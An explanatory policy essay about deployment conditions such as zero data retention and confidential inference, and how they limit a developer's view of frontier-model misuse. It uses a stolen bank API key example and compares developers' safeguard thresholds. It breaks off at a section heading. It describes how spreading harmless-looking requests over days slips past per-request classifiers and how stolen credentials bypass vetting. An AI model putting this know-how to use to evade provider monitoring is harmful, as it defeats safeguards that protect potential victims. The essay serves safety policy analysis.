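# Deployment conditions for AI models whose misuse the developer cannot see

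## How a developer loses sight of the use of its model

Most people and firms that use a large AI model never hold a copy of it. The developer, or a cloud company that works with the developer, runs the model on its own machines. Customers send text (the prompt) and receive text back (the output). The developer can read and record these exchanges and look for misuse, meaning use of the model by a person or group to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Several arrangements now limit or remove this visibility. Some providers promise to delete prompts at once, some customers hold the encryption keys themselves, and some agencies run models on classified networks with no connection to the developer. Whoever sets the conditions for such a deployment has to judge which safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or interrupt misuse) still work there and whether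 they are enough.

Suppose a bank's engineers use a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, under zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. A thief obtains one of the bank's keys to the application programming interface (API), the channel through which the bank's programs call the model. The key is a string of characters that identifies the bank as the customer. On the first day, the thief asks how a certain brand of remote-access gateway checks passwords. Two days later, the thief asks for a script that sorts a list of server names, and after that for an explanation of a database error. The bank's own staff routinely make such requests. The provider's automated checks pass each request, the model answers, and the provider deletes the text.

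Theft of the kind in the bank illustration is a known problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts to misuse AI models involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers, and that such cases are difficult to detect unless someone can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives no count of these cases and made the claim while announcing its own monitoring system, so the claim is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

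### One request, from prompt to deletion

When the thief's prompt arrives, the provider's software checks the stolen key. The provider then knows which account is calling, under which contract and who pays, but not who is typing. It can refuse the call at this point or cap the number of calls the account may make.

Next, the prompt may pass through a per-request classifier, an automated system that judges one prompt or output by itself, and the provider can block the prompt at this point. The model needs the text in usable form in the machine's memory to produce an answer, so ordinary ZDR hides nothing during processing, and its promise applies only afterwards. A classifier can also examine the output and stop it before it reaches the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company's existing safety systems for ZDR customers work this way,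 on each interaction individually.

Some data derived from a prompt remains stored after the model answers, for technical reasons. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a cache of encrypted key/value tensors, which are intermediate numbers the model computed from the prompt. The cache saves computation when a later prompt begins with the same text, and OpenAI keeps it for no more than 24 hours.

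The ordinary service and the ZDR service differ in what OpenAI keeps after the model has answered. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect against harm. An investigator who becomes suspicious on day ten can therefore go back to the logs from day one. For ZDR customers, those logs exclude prompts and responses. OpenAI still has account details, billing information and usage statistics, which might reveal a thief who makes calls at unusual hours or in unusual volumes, though a patient thief can avoid doing either.

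The provider in the bank's case has several chances to intervene while a request is in progress, and it can suspend the account at any time afterwards. But it can no longer do cross-request monitoring, which is the automated analysis of many requests together, over time and sometimes across several accounts. That monitoring matters in this attack because only the sequence of requests is suspicious.

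### Four causes of blindness

In the bank's case, the problem is missing records. The provider's software could read every word as it passed through, but it never had two days of text to compare. A remedy has to keep either the content itself or some reduced record of it.

When someone else holds the encryption keys, the records exist but the provider's staff cannot open them, although its software sometimes can. OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer customer-held records, meaning prompts and outputs in storage that the customer controls. The provider's automated systems may analyse these records and send out a safety signal, a limited notice that gives, for instance, the category and severity of the suspected misuse but not the content. Confidential inference extends the protection to processing by running the model inside hardware that shields prompts, outputs and weights from the operator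 of the machine. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz, November 2026) reports that OpenAI is alpha testing a service of this type. The test covers a small group of business customers, and *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) adds that outsiders are meant to be able to verify the security of the hardware through attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. Knowing that a deployment is encrypted is therefore of little help in judging it without also knowing which software can read the text and what that software may report to whom.

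A model can also run on systems the developer has no connection to, such as a classified network, a company's own servers, or the computer of anyone who has downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer then cannot see the model being used or check records of that use later.

The last cause applies even when the developer can read everything, because the content of a request does not reveal its purpose. A bank's security team may ask a model to find the flaw in a login page in order to repair it, and a thief may use identical words in order to get in. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* acknowledges that some capabilities of the company's strongest models serve both benign and malicious ends. More context helps. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays an example in which requests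 that each resemble ordinary research reveal an attempted cyberattack when read together.

Even a complete transcript may not show whether a model was misused. Companies hire testers to break into their own systems, and the transcript of an authorised test may look just like that of a crime. The difference is whether the company gave permission, which has to be checked outside the conversation. If the provider had kept the thief's requests, it might have noticed the pattern, but it would still have had to ask the bank whether the bank had ordered a test.

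### What each arrangement leaves visible

When another company resells a model, the developer may not be the one that handles the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor on its own API, on Claude Platform on AWS and on Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud company is the processor, and records that the service must retain stay in its environment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports the same split for Anthropic's new monitoring system, with the cloud company operating the safeguards on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments. Anthropic can therefore have quite different views of two customers who use the same Claude model through Amazon, one on Claude Platform on AWS and the other on Bedrock.

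The common arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees during a request | What it sees afterwards | What it knows of the user | Can it cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Full prompt and output, mainly through automated checks | Logged content for a limited time, 30 days by default at OpenAI | The account, its payments and its usage; individuals only if the customer identifies them | Yes, at once |
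| Zero data retention | Full prompt and output, through automated checks | No content, apart from listed exceptions; account and usage data | As with the ordinary API | Yes, but with little evidence for the decision |
| Customer-held records | Full prompt and output, through automated checks | Staff see a safety signal; automated systems can analyse the stored content | The account; the customer can trace the individual | Yes, on the strength of the signal |
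| Confidential inference | Nothing readable by staff; software inside the shielded hardware can run checks | Only what that software reports | The account | Yes, by refusing further requests |
| Resale through a cloud provider | Varies: on some platforms the cloud company runs the checks | Varies: retained records may stay with the cloud company | Often only what the cloud company passes on | Usually with the cloud company's help |
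| Classified or on-premises system | Nothing, if there is no connection | Only what the customer reports | The institution, seldom the individual | Weakly: by contract, or by letting a licence key lapse |
| Open weights | Nothing | Only what becomes public | Nothing reliable | No |

In the upper rows, "the account" usually means a company, and the people using the model through it may be thousands of employees or the customers of an app the company has built. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. This is sensible when the customer keeps good logs and reads them. But when a thief holds a valid key, it relies on the customer to notice the misuse, and the theft itself is some reason to doubt that the customer is watching closely enough.

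### The fine print of zero data retention

ZDR requires the developer's agreement, and its availability can depend on the model. OpenAI requires customers to get prior approval and accept further terms. Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a second organisation under the same account does not get it automatically. Anthropic also requires 30 days of retention for its covered models, which are those capable enough that it requires retained records for safety monitoring, unless it expressly authorises otherwise.

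OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw models from ZDR for a particular customer with advance written notice. It names two fallbacks. Under "Private Retention", it keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes human review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it may impose where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI can therefore end ZDR for a customer it is seriously worried about, but it first needs some grounds for worry.

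Within an approved account, coverage depends on the endpoint, the address in the API that offers a particular function. OpenAI's main endpoints for generating text and transcribing speech qualify. About half of the listed endpoints do not, including those for uploaded files, batches of queued jobs, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's data) and persistent conversations. These functions depend on application state, data that the provider must store for the feature to work, such as a batch job waiting to run. Even eligible endpoints store some data briefly. For example, OpenAI keeps responses that run in background mode on disk for roughly ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect them.

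Anthropic also excludes some features from ZDR. It retains batches for 29 days and the containers in which its code-execution tool runs for up to 30 days. Its API does not block ZDR customers from calling ineligible features. The company treats such a call as the customer's choice to give up ZDR for that data, so a developer at the bank could do so without noticing. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, found similar exceptions in Google's documentation. A feature that bases answers on Google Search can store derived queries for up to three days, and the equivalent for Google Maps can keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

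The promise does not cover third-party tools. A model can call an outside service in the middle of a task, often through an MCP server (a program that exposes tools to models under a common protocol), and that service's retention policy applies to whatever the model sends it. Both companies warn customers of this. Fragments of evidence of misuse may therefore remain with a firm that has no duty to examine them and does not know what the rest of the conversation contained.

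Two exceptions concern harmful content. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files on submission, and if its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps that image for manual review, even under ZDR. Anthropic's exception is broader. If its automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever the arrangement.

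The two-year rule does not help the developer see the misuse in the bank's case. Data is retained only after a per-request check flags it, and none of the thief's requests looks like misuse on its own. The exception therefore preserves evidence only of misuse that is recognisable in a single exchange.

### Why customers ask for it

Many cautious institutions refuse to let a developer retain their data, even though deletion makes misuse harder to detect, and their reasons have little to do with hiding anything. Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. These customers accept review of flagged content, but want their own cleared and trained staff to do it. A company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may also have to notify all of its own customers, amend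 its agreements with them and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. These accounts come from the more than 100 customers with whom Anthropic designed its product, which Help Net Security rightly calls a self-selected group of large buyers. They are still credible descriptions of what banks and law firms must comply with.

Hospitals and insurers in the United States must protect patient information under a law known as HIPAA, which does not necessarily require them to delete it, though many people assume it does. Anthropic tells customers who handle such data to use a separate arrangement built on encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic may retain data under this arrangement, and it says these customers do not also need zero data retention (ZDR). A compliance department may therefore ask for more than the law requires, so a developer negotiating conditions has reason to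 find out which rule the customer has in mind.

Companies also fear that the AI provider itself will learn their trade secrets. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) describes executives who worry that their "secret sauce" will reach competitors, or that OpenAI and Anthropic will build rival products. Both companies state that they do not train on enterprise data, but security experts told Forlini that a provider could learn from customers in subtler ways, without training on their data directly. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned in July 2026 that companies using AI give up both money and the knowledge they must reveal to make it useful. Microsoft has its own products to sell to those companies. Forlini reports no proven leak, but the fears still affect what companies buy.

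Some firms now look to running open models on equipment they control. Forlini notes that this takes more expertise and that the models may lag behind the best commercial ones in areas such as coding. If a retention rule drives a customer from a hosted model to downloaded weights, that customer moves from the top row of the table to the bottom. Whether this adds to the risk depends on how much weaker the open model is at the dangerous tasks.

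### Structured access, and the parts of it that need eyes

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) makes the standard case for developers to keep powerful models themselves and give users remote access. He argued against treating the release of AI as a question of publication, in which developers choose which code, data or weights to disclose. Selective disclosure cannot work for a technology with good and bad uses, he argued, because no amount of information lets a user do only the good things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed to generate text, because its developers worried about offensive outputs. Users could not use the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it for anything. Disclosure is also irreversible, and recipients can pass on what they receive.

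A developer can let people use a model through an interface while keeping the model file on a server. Shevlane divides the controls that this permits into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how, either through the software or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. The developer of a hosted model can set different terms for different users, limit the number of queries, watch for violations, block offenders, change the rules later and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane notes that when software runs on the user's own hardware, the developer has no direct way to monitor and police its use, and that licence keys are a weaker substitute.

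ZDR and confidential inference keep the model hosted but remove some of the provider's visibility that this scheme relied on, which affects some controls more than others. Controls on modification still work well, because the thief with the bank's key never has the weights and so cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. Quotas against copying a model by collecting its outputs need only a count of calls, which the provider still has. Vetting and access tiers (levels of capability or of relaxed safeguards open only to users who meet stated requirements) also still work, since both depend on what the provider knows about the account. However, a thief with a stolen key can bypass both, because the key gives the thief the access the bank was approved for.

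Zero data retention (ZDR) most weakens rules about what a model may be used for. Shevlane describes how OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, into generally safe ones such as extracting keywords, forbidden ones such as spam, and others to be decided case by case. The developer can enforce such rules, he wrote, because it can monitor how people interact with the model. In another of his examples, a company builds a chatbot that answers only questions about mathematics, and the provider could notice from the prompts if the company quietly made it more open-ended. Under ZDR, a classifier may catch a single forbidden request, but the provider has no series of prompts in which to notice a slow drift away from the agreed purpose.

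The power to revoke access is the advantage of hosting that developers can most easily overstate. The provider can still disable the bank's key in seconds, but it must first learn of the misuse. Unless a per-request check flags the misuse or the usage data look odd, the provider will hear of it from the bank, the police or a victim, possibly after the harm is done. Retracting a dangerous capability has the same limitation, because someone must first connect the harm with the model.

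Shevlane did recognise that monitoring has drawbacks. He discusses at length the objection that structured access centralises power in developers, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. That answer does not address the concern of a company whose secrets pass through the developer's logs. He says that monitoring can respect privacy, and cites work on "structured transparency", whose standard example is a sniffer dog that signals explosives in a bag without revealing what else is inside. In his conclusion he describes user privacy as a question still to be worked out. The safety signals that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer are attempts to apply this idea, and their value depends on what the automated system can recognise and on whether anyone acts on the signals.

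## Deciding which capabilities should not be offered unobserved

Whoever sets the conditions has to decide capability by capability, because the importance of keeping records depends on what the model can do. If a thief with the bank's key could do nothing worse than write fluent phishing emails, deleting the provider's records would do little harm. Deletion matters far more when the model can break into a power company's network without help. Working through five questions in order makes the decision easier to reach and for someone else to check.

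1. How severe is the worst plausible misuse? In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous models, harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability whose worst misuse falls far short of that can go to ZDR customers with the ordinary checks.
2. How much uplift does the model give, meaning how much does it raise a person's chance of causing harm over what other tools allow? The answer depends on which tools are in the comparison.
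3. Does the misuse show in one request, or only over many? If a single prompt gives it away, a per-request classifier can block it and the provider needs no stored text.
4. Can anyone undo the harm, and how soon does it follow the request? Late detection is tolerable if the victim can restore everything from a backup. If nobody can repair the damage, monitoring helps only when it works faster than the attacker.
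5. Could the attacker get the same help elsewhere? This comes last because the answer depends on other developers and may change within months.

If the worst misuse is minor or the uplift is slight, the provider can end the assessment there. There is a case for observation when misuse would be severe, the model adds real uplift, and the pattern of misuse shows only across many requests. The answer to the fifth question can weaken that case, but it cannot establish one when those conditions are not met.

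OpenAI already asks most of these questions. It tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. None of these criteria covers the third question, which determines whether ZDR makes a difference. Anthropic does address that question in *Covered Models*, which justifies the retention rule on the ground that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. OpenAI conceded the same point in August 2026 but continued to offer ZDR on its frontier models.

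### Where developers draw the line

The thresholds below come from Anthropic's list of covered models, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), and OpenAI's framework. The Google DeepMind entry comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Anthropic elsewhere abbreviates its two weapons thresholds as CB-1 and CB-2.

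| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, covered model | Substantially more than earlier Claude models in, for instance, software engineering, science or cybersecurity, with elevated risk from misuse | Retained prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, by default |
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual testing for ways round the safeguards, security controls |
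| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, across more kinds of use |
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against misaligned models in large internal deployments |
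| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering of a threat without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
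| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Further assessment or safeguards, the usual consequence in such frameworks |

Of these documents, only the list of covered models links a capability to record-keeping. Anthropic's scaling policy does not mention ZDR. For the first weapons threshold, it recommends restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures to detect violations quickly, so a developer could rely on restrictions alone if it could show that they are hard to get round. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had nonetheless completed an internal report by April 2026 on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. The rule for covered models followed in June.

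The scaling policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks. The Forum's survey, published eleven days before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, still listed one for Anthropic. Cyberattacks, the capability most relevant to a stolen business key, are therefore covered by a support page instead. Anthropic's Board must approve changes to the scaling policy, but the support page describes no comparable approval step.

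In June, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page listed no zero data retention (ZDR) option for these models. By late November, eligible customers could use ZDR with the Fable models for their own internal business applications, temporarily, until Anthropic's customer-held records are available. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default and Anthropic lists no ZDR option for the Mythos models.

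Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, anyone may use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Its practice in November thus amounts to allowing some unobserved use where it has blocked the most dangerous tasks, and requiring records where it has not. This division seems sensible, provided that the blocks hold against someone who can try repeatedly without leaving a record.

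OpenAI's framework does not mention ZDR either. It lets the company justify its safeguards by arguing that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. One such argument can be enough for a given route to harm. ZDR weakens the monitoring argument by removing the analysis of usage patterns across stored text and the human investigations that OpenAI lists as support for it. ZDR also weakens the trust argument, because OpenAI suggests testing it by widening access gradually while watching carefully for abuse.

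OpenAI must also reassess a model when a significant change in deployment conditions makes its earlier safeguards report inapplicable. OpenAI gives fine-tuning and the release of weights as examples. A move to zero data retention would seem to qualify if the earlier report relied on monitoring. It is unclear how strong the replacement evidence must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the rules on safeguards specify no level of assurance.

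At the Critical level, the published framework is a poor guide to current practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, and that it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that the company was rewriting the framework. By the following month, according to CX Today, OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra with "critical" cyber capabilities. The 2025 version of the framework contains no safeguard standard for such a model and no rule on whether ZDR customers may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company monitors frontier models across "most" internal and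 external settings, which allows for exceptions.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as the Forum reproduces it, is based on capability and expected harm and does not depend on whether the developer can observe how the model is used. The Forum found broad agreement among developers on two warning signs: a model that greatly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. Developers have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help, so two companies could get the same test results for a model and reach different decisions about ZDR.

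### Marginal risk and the four-month lag

The fifth question rests on the argument from marginal risk, which holds that a developer should answer only for harm beyond what other tools allow. If the thief could download an equally capable model, refusing ZDR to the bank would deprive the bank of confidentiality without protecting anyone. The argument is strong because a restriction that attackers can quickly get around mostly burdens honest customers.

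Its weakness is the choice of baseline. Suppose a novice had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster with the tools of 2021, and five developers in turn released models that each added another one in a thousand. The last developer could truthfully say that it had raised the risk by only a fifth, from five in a thousand to six. Measured against 2021, the risk would have grown sixfold, and no developer would have found its own step alarming. OpenAI avoids this drift by using a fixed baseline of 2021. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, giving a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

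Both companies nevertheless allow for the moving baseline. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that a pause by one developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The company must also describe how its competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, show that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the other developer. Similarly, an applicant who relies on marginal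 risk to request ZDR should name the alternative model and show that it performs the dangerous task about as well.

Open-weight models are the most important alternative, because nobody can observe their use or withdraw them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anthropic designated Fable 5 as a covered model on 9 June, so on that estimate open models would have caught up around 9 October. Fable 5 was still covered in late November. If the estimate also held for the dangerous tasks, the rule was by then inconveniencing hospitals and banks while a competent attacker could run a similar model on rented machines.

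That is a strong reason to doubt lasting restrictions on any particular model, but a weaker reason to give up observation at the frontier, where each new release opens a new gap. Anthropic's rule partly follows this logic, since it applies to named models and leaves earlier ones under their existing ZDR terms, but the list has no end dates for designations. A review every few months that tests the best open model on the same dangerous tasks would fit the evidence better, because an average lag may overstate or understate the lag on any one task.

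A four-month delay can also be useful. A software company with early access to a model that finds vulnerabilities can search its own products, fix them and distribute the fixes before attackers have an equivalent model. The delay is less useful to a hospital that installs updates once a year. It helps little against biological threats, because new vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer than four months. The value of delay therefore depends on whether defenders can use it, and a developer that restricts a capability to gain time ought to be able to say who is using that time.

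### Confidentiality against observation

The argument for privacy is strongest where the law requires confidentiality. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code punishes doctors, lawyers and other professionals who disclose their clients' secrets. Gosign, a vendor, examined several ways of buying Mythos 5 and concluded that mandatory retention ruled out all of them for such work. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) gives a similar warning about Fable 5. A cautious law firm will not want to be the test case, even though neither source is a court ruling and both were written for companies with something to sell.

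Defenders of observation can answer that confidentiality concerns who sees a secret and for what purpose, and need not require immediate deletion. Anthropic assesses the retained text with automated systems by default and deletes it after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. This meets part of the objection, but Gosign says such contracts often lack a limit on purpose, and a provider that searches a client's file for signs of crime is using it for a purpose the client did not choose.

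Keeping records for every powerful model also raises a broader worry about surveillance. A few companies would hold copies of the working thoughts of clinics, law firms and newspapers. Thieves could steal these records, and courts could demand them. A provider could later widen the search from weapons to conduct that is merely unwelcome. Most of the people observed would have done nothing wrong, while a careful attacker who knew about the logs could switch to an open model.

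Some attackers are careless, and a customer can be innocent when the user is not. The bank, for example, did nothing wrong, but it would presumably want to know that a thief was using its key. This reply addresses the objection about innocence better than the one about power. Limiting what the provider may search for, and having outsiders check that it keeps to those limits, would do more to address concerns about power.

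Withholding the best models can also cause harm, which is often left out of safety arguments. A hospital that cannot accept data retention may diagnose patients less accurately or miss flaws in its own network that attackers could find. Anthropic says eligible customers can still use its earlier models under ZDR, but it designates a model as covered because the model is a substantial step up from its predecessors. Hospitals would probably also benefit from any improvement large enough to matter to attackers.

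OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to resolve the dilemma by having customers hold the records. When OpenAI announced its version in August 2026, only early customers were testing it, so the company was still accepting a gap in detection that it had itself described. That is reasonable for most capabilities. But where misuse could kill thousands of people and can be detected only across many requests, the provider should retain records by default and meet its duty of confidentiality by restricting who and what can read them.

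### Vulnerabilities, pathogens and persuasion

The harm from finding software vulnerabilities varies widely. Explaining a flaw in a small web application is far from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every company treats discovering zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, as a major marker. The Forum also notes that developers' frameworks for uplift concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the best-resourced groups, which could do the greatest harm. It adds that the frameworks leave open how to count many small attacks that together put defenders at a disadvantage. Each attack might look trivial to the provider, and only monitoring across accounts would reveal the total.

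A provider can rarely tell from a single request whether the user is a defender, so the third question favours observation. The fourth complicates this, because a repair closes the flaw but does not bring back stolen data, and an automated attack may be over before anyone analyses the logs. So logs are more useful against a thief who explores for days than against one who strikes within the hour. A provider could reasonably let ZDR customers find and repair flaws, but withhold the ability to build working attacks on well-defended systems from anyone it neither observes nor has vetted. The four-month lag is a reason to revisit that line often.

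OpenAI's framework warns that the spread of Critical capabilities involving pathogens could cause millions of deaths. Uplift depends on the user's expertise and resources. The lower thresholds concern novices, while for novel weapons Anthropic considers a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described this higher threshold as significant help towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the company has instead asked whether the model can replace a scarce specialist, for weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The newer wording is easier to test, but the attacker it describes could pass for the kind of respectable laboratory that asks for ZDR.

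A classifier can stop some dangerous biology requests because they are obvious on their own, but others look like ordinary research. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and the tests include troubleshooting laboratory processes, which honest biologists do all the time. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, but the physical work beforehand is likely to take weeks or months, so a month of records gives investigators a chance to intervene. Observation is therefore more valuable here than in a fast cyberattack. Providers should block the most dangerous help for every unobserved customer and exempt only vetted laboratories that accept monitoring, even though this will delay some legitimate research.

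Mass persuasion almost reverses the pattern. A single persuasive message looks like any other advertisement or speech, so a campaign becomes visible only through its volume and coordination. On the third question alone, persuasion would need observation more than either of the other capabilities. The dispute is over the first question. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lie with society at large. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that the need for a wider response does not excuse the developer. He pointed out that the earlier framework had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act.

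Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's reason does not show the risk to be small. An election swung by deception might do enormous damage without a countable number of deaths. But the fifth question still gives a strong reason against compulsory records, because open models already write fluent propaganda and a campaign can spread its work over several of them. Reading the confidential prompts of every hospital and law firm would be a large intrusion for the sake of finding a few propagandists. Fraud is easier to address, and according to the Forum, Meta has a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. The provider can still cap sudden surges under ZDR, and the platforms where the messages appear can look for coordination without seeing any prompts.

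## Vetting customers and setting access tiers

A provider that cannot see how customers use a capability can still choose which customers get it. It then relies on knowing, before the first request, who the user is and what they would lose if misuse were discovered. Knowing the user's identity lets investigators act after misuse, and the risk of loss gives the user a reason to behave even without monitoring.

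A rational user will refrain from misuse if p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance of discovery, L is the loss that would follow and G is the gain. Suppose an attack would bring in $1 million. A bank that stands to lose $100 million in fines, contracts and reputation should refrain even if the chance of discovery is only 2 per cent, because its expected loss is $2 million. A shell company with only $10,000 to lose has no such reason to refrain, even if discovery is certain. Deleting the records lowers p for both, and the provider can compensate by raising L only if the customer has enough to lose. A foreign intelligence service may not expect any loss, even if it is discovered.

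OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes a company programme based on the premise that cyber capabilities should be widely available to defenders, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. When the developer cannot observe a deployment, some of those safeguards are missing, so access has to depend more on trust in the customer.

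### From application to revocation

OpenAI publishes the application form, contract and rules of its cybersecurity programme. The programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and now belongs to Daybreak, the company's suite of security products. It has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Suppose the bank applies because its engineers keep getting refusals when they test the bank's own login pages.

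The bank must prove its identity when it applies for access. Such checks are called know-your-customer, a term that comes from banks' own checks on people who open accounts. OpenAI's application ends with a check of identity and basic company information. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, any employee may start a company's application, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

OpenAI also looks at the organisation and its purpose. It may ask about the bank's security capabilities, the tasks it wants help with and the workspace it will use, and it weighs whether the applicant could strengthen the security of others. A purchase does not guarantee approval. Purpose is hardest to verify, because it concerns the future and a front company can copy a convincing answer from a real consultancy's website. A reviewer learns more from a track record that outsiders can confirm. *Trusted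 Access for Cyber*, the OpenAI post that introduced the programme, offers grants of API credits on this basis, to teams with a history of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Under OpenAI's terms, the bank warrants that its application is true, must report material changes, and may give access only to its own staff who need it. It is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. If use of those credentials breaches the terms and harms outsiders, the bank must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities, and the usual limits on the bank's own liability do not apply. This gives the bank a strong reason to protect its credentials, but a company with no assets could sign the same terms with little to lose.

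The bank must also tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone else is using its credentials. But the bank may be reluctant to report a theft, because OpenAI can cut off its access and bill it for the unauthorized use. A developer that wants early reports would do better to promise lenient treatment to customers who come forward quickly.

Providers can limit what an approval unlocks. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a Blue approval applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Refusals stay at the standard level until an administrator enables Daybreak, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the user must also switch it on. A provider can also cap the number of calls without seeing their text. Caps are more useful against someone searching a large program for flaws, which takes many calls, than against someone working on a pathogen, who may need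 only one good answer.

Much of the remaining work falls to the customer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) requires individual members to adopt hardware security keys from September. A person must physically hold one of these small devices to log in. OpenAI also advises customers to run security work in isolated environments, specify which systems they may test, and let an automated reviewer check risky actions before the software carries them out. A developer that keeps no records has good reason to make such advice a condition of access. It could also require customers to log their own use and have someone other than the users read the logs.

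OpenAI may ask for further documents at any time, impose new conditions, or suspend access without a refund. But the programme's terms don't schedule further checks, so something has to prompt a review, and few things will under zero data retention (ZDR). If approvals expired after, say, six months unless customers renewed them, reviews would happen even when nobody was suspicious.

### Differential access

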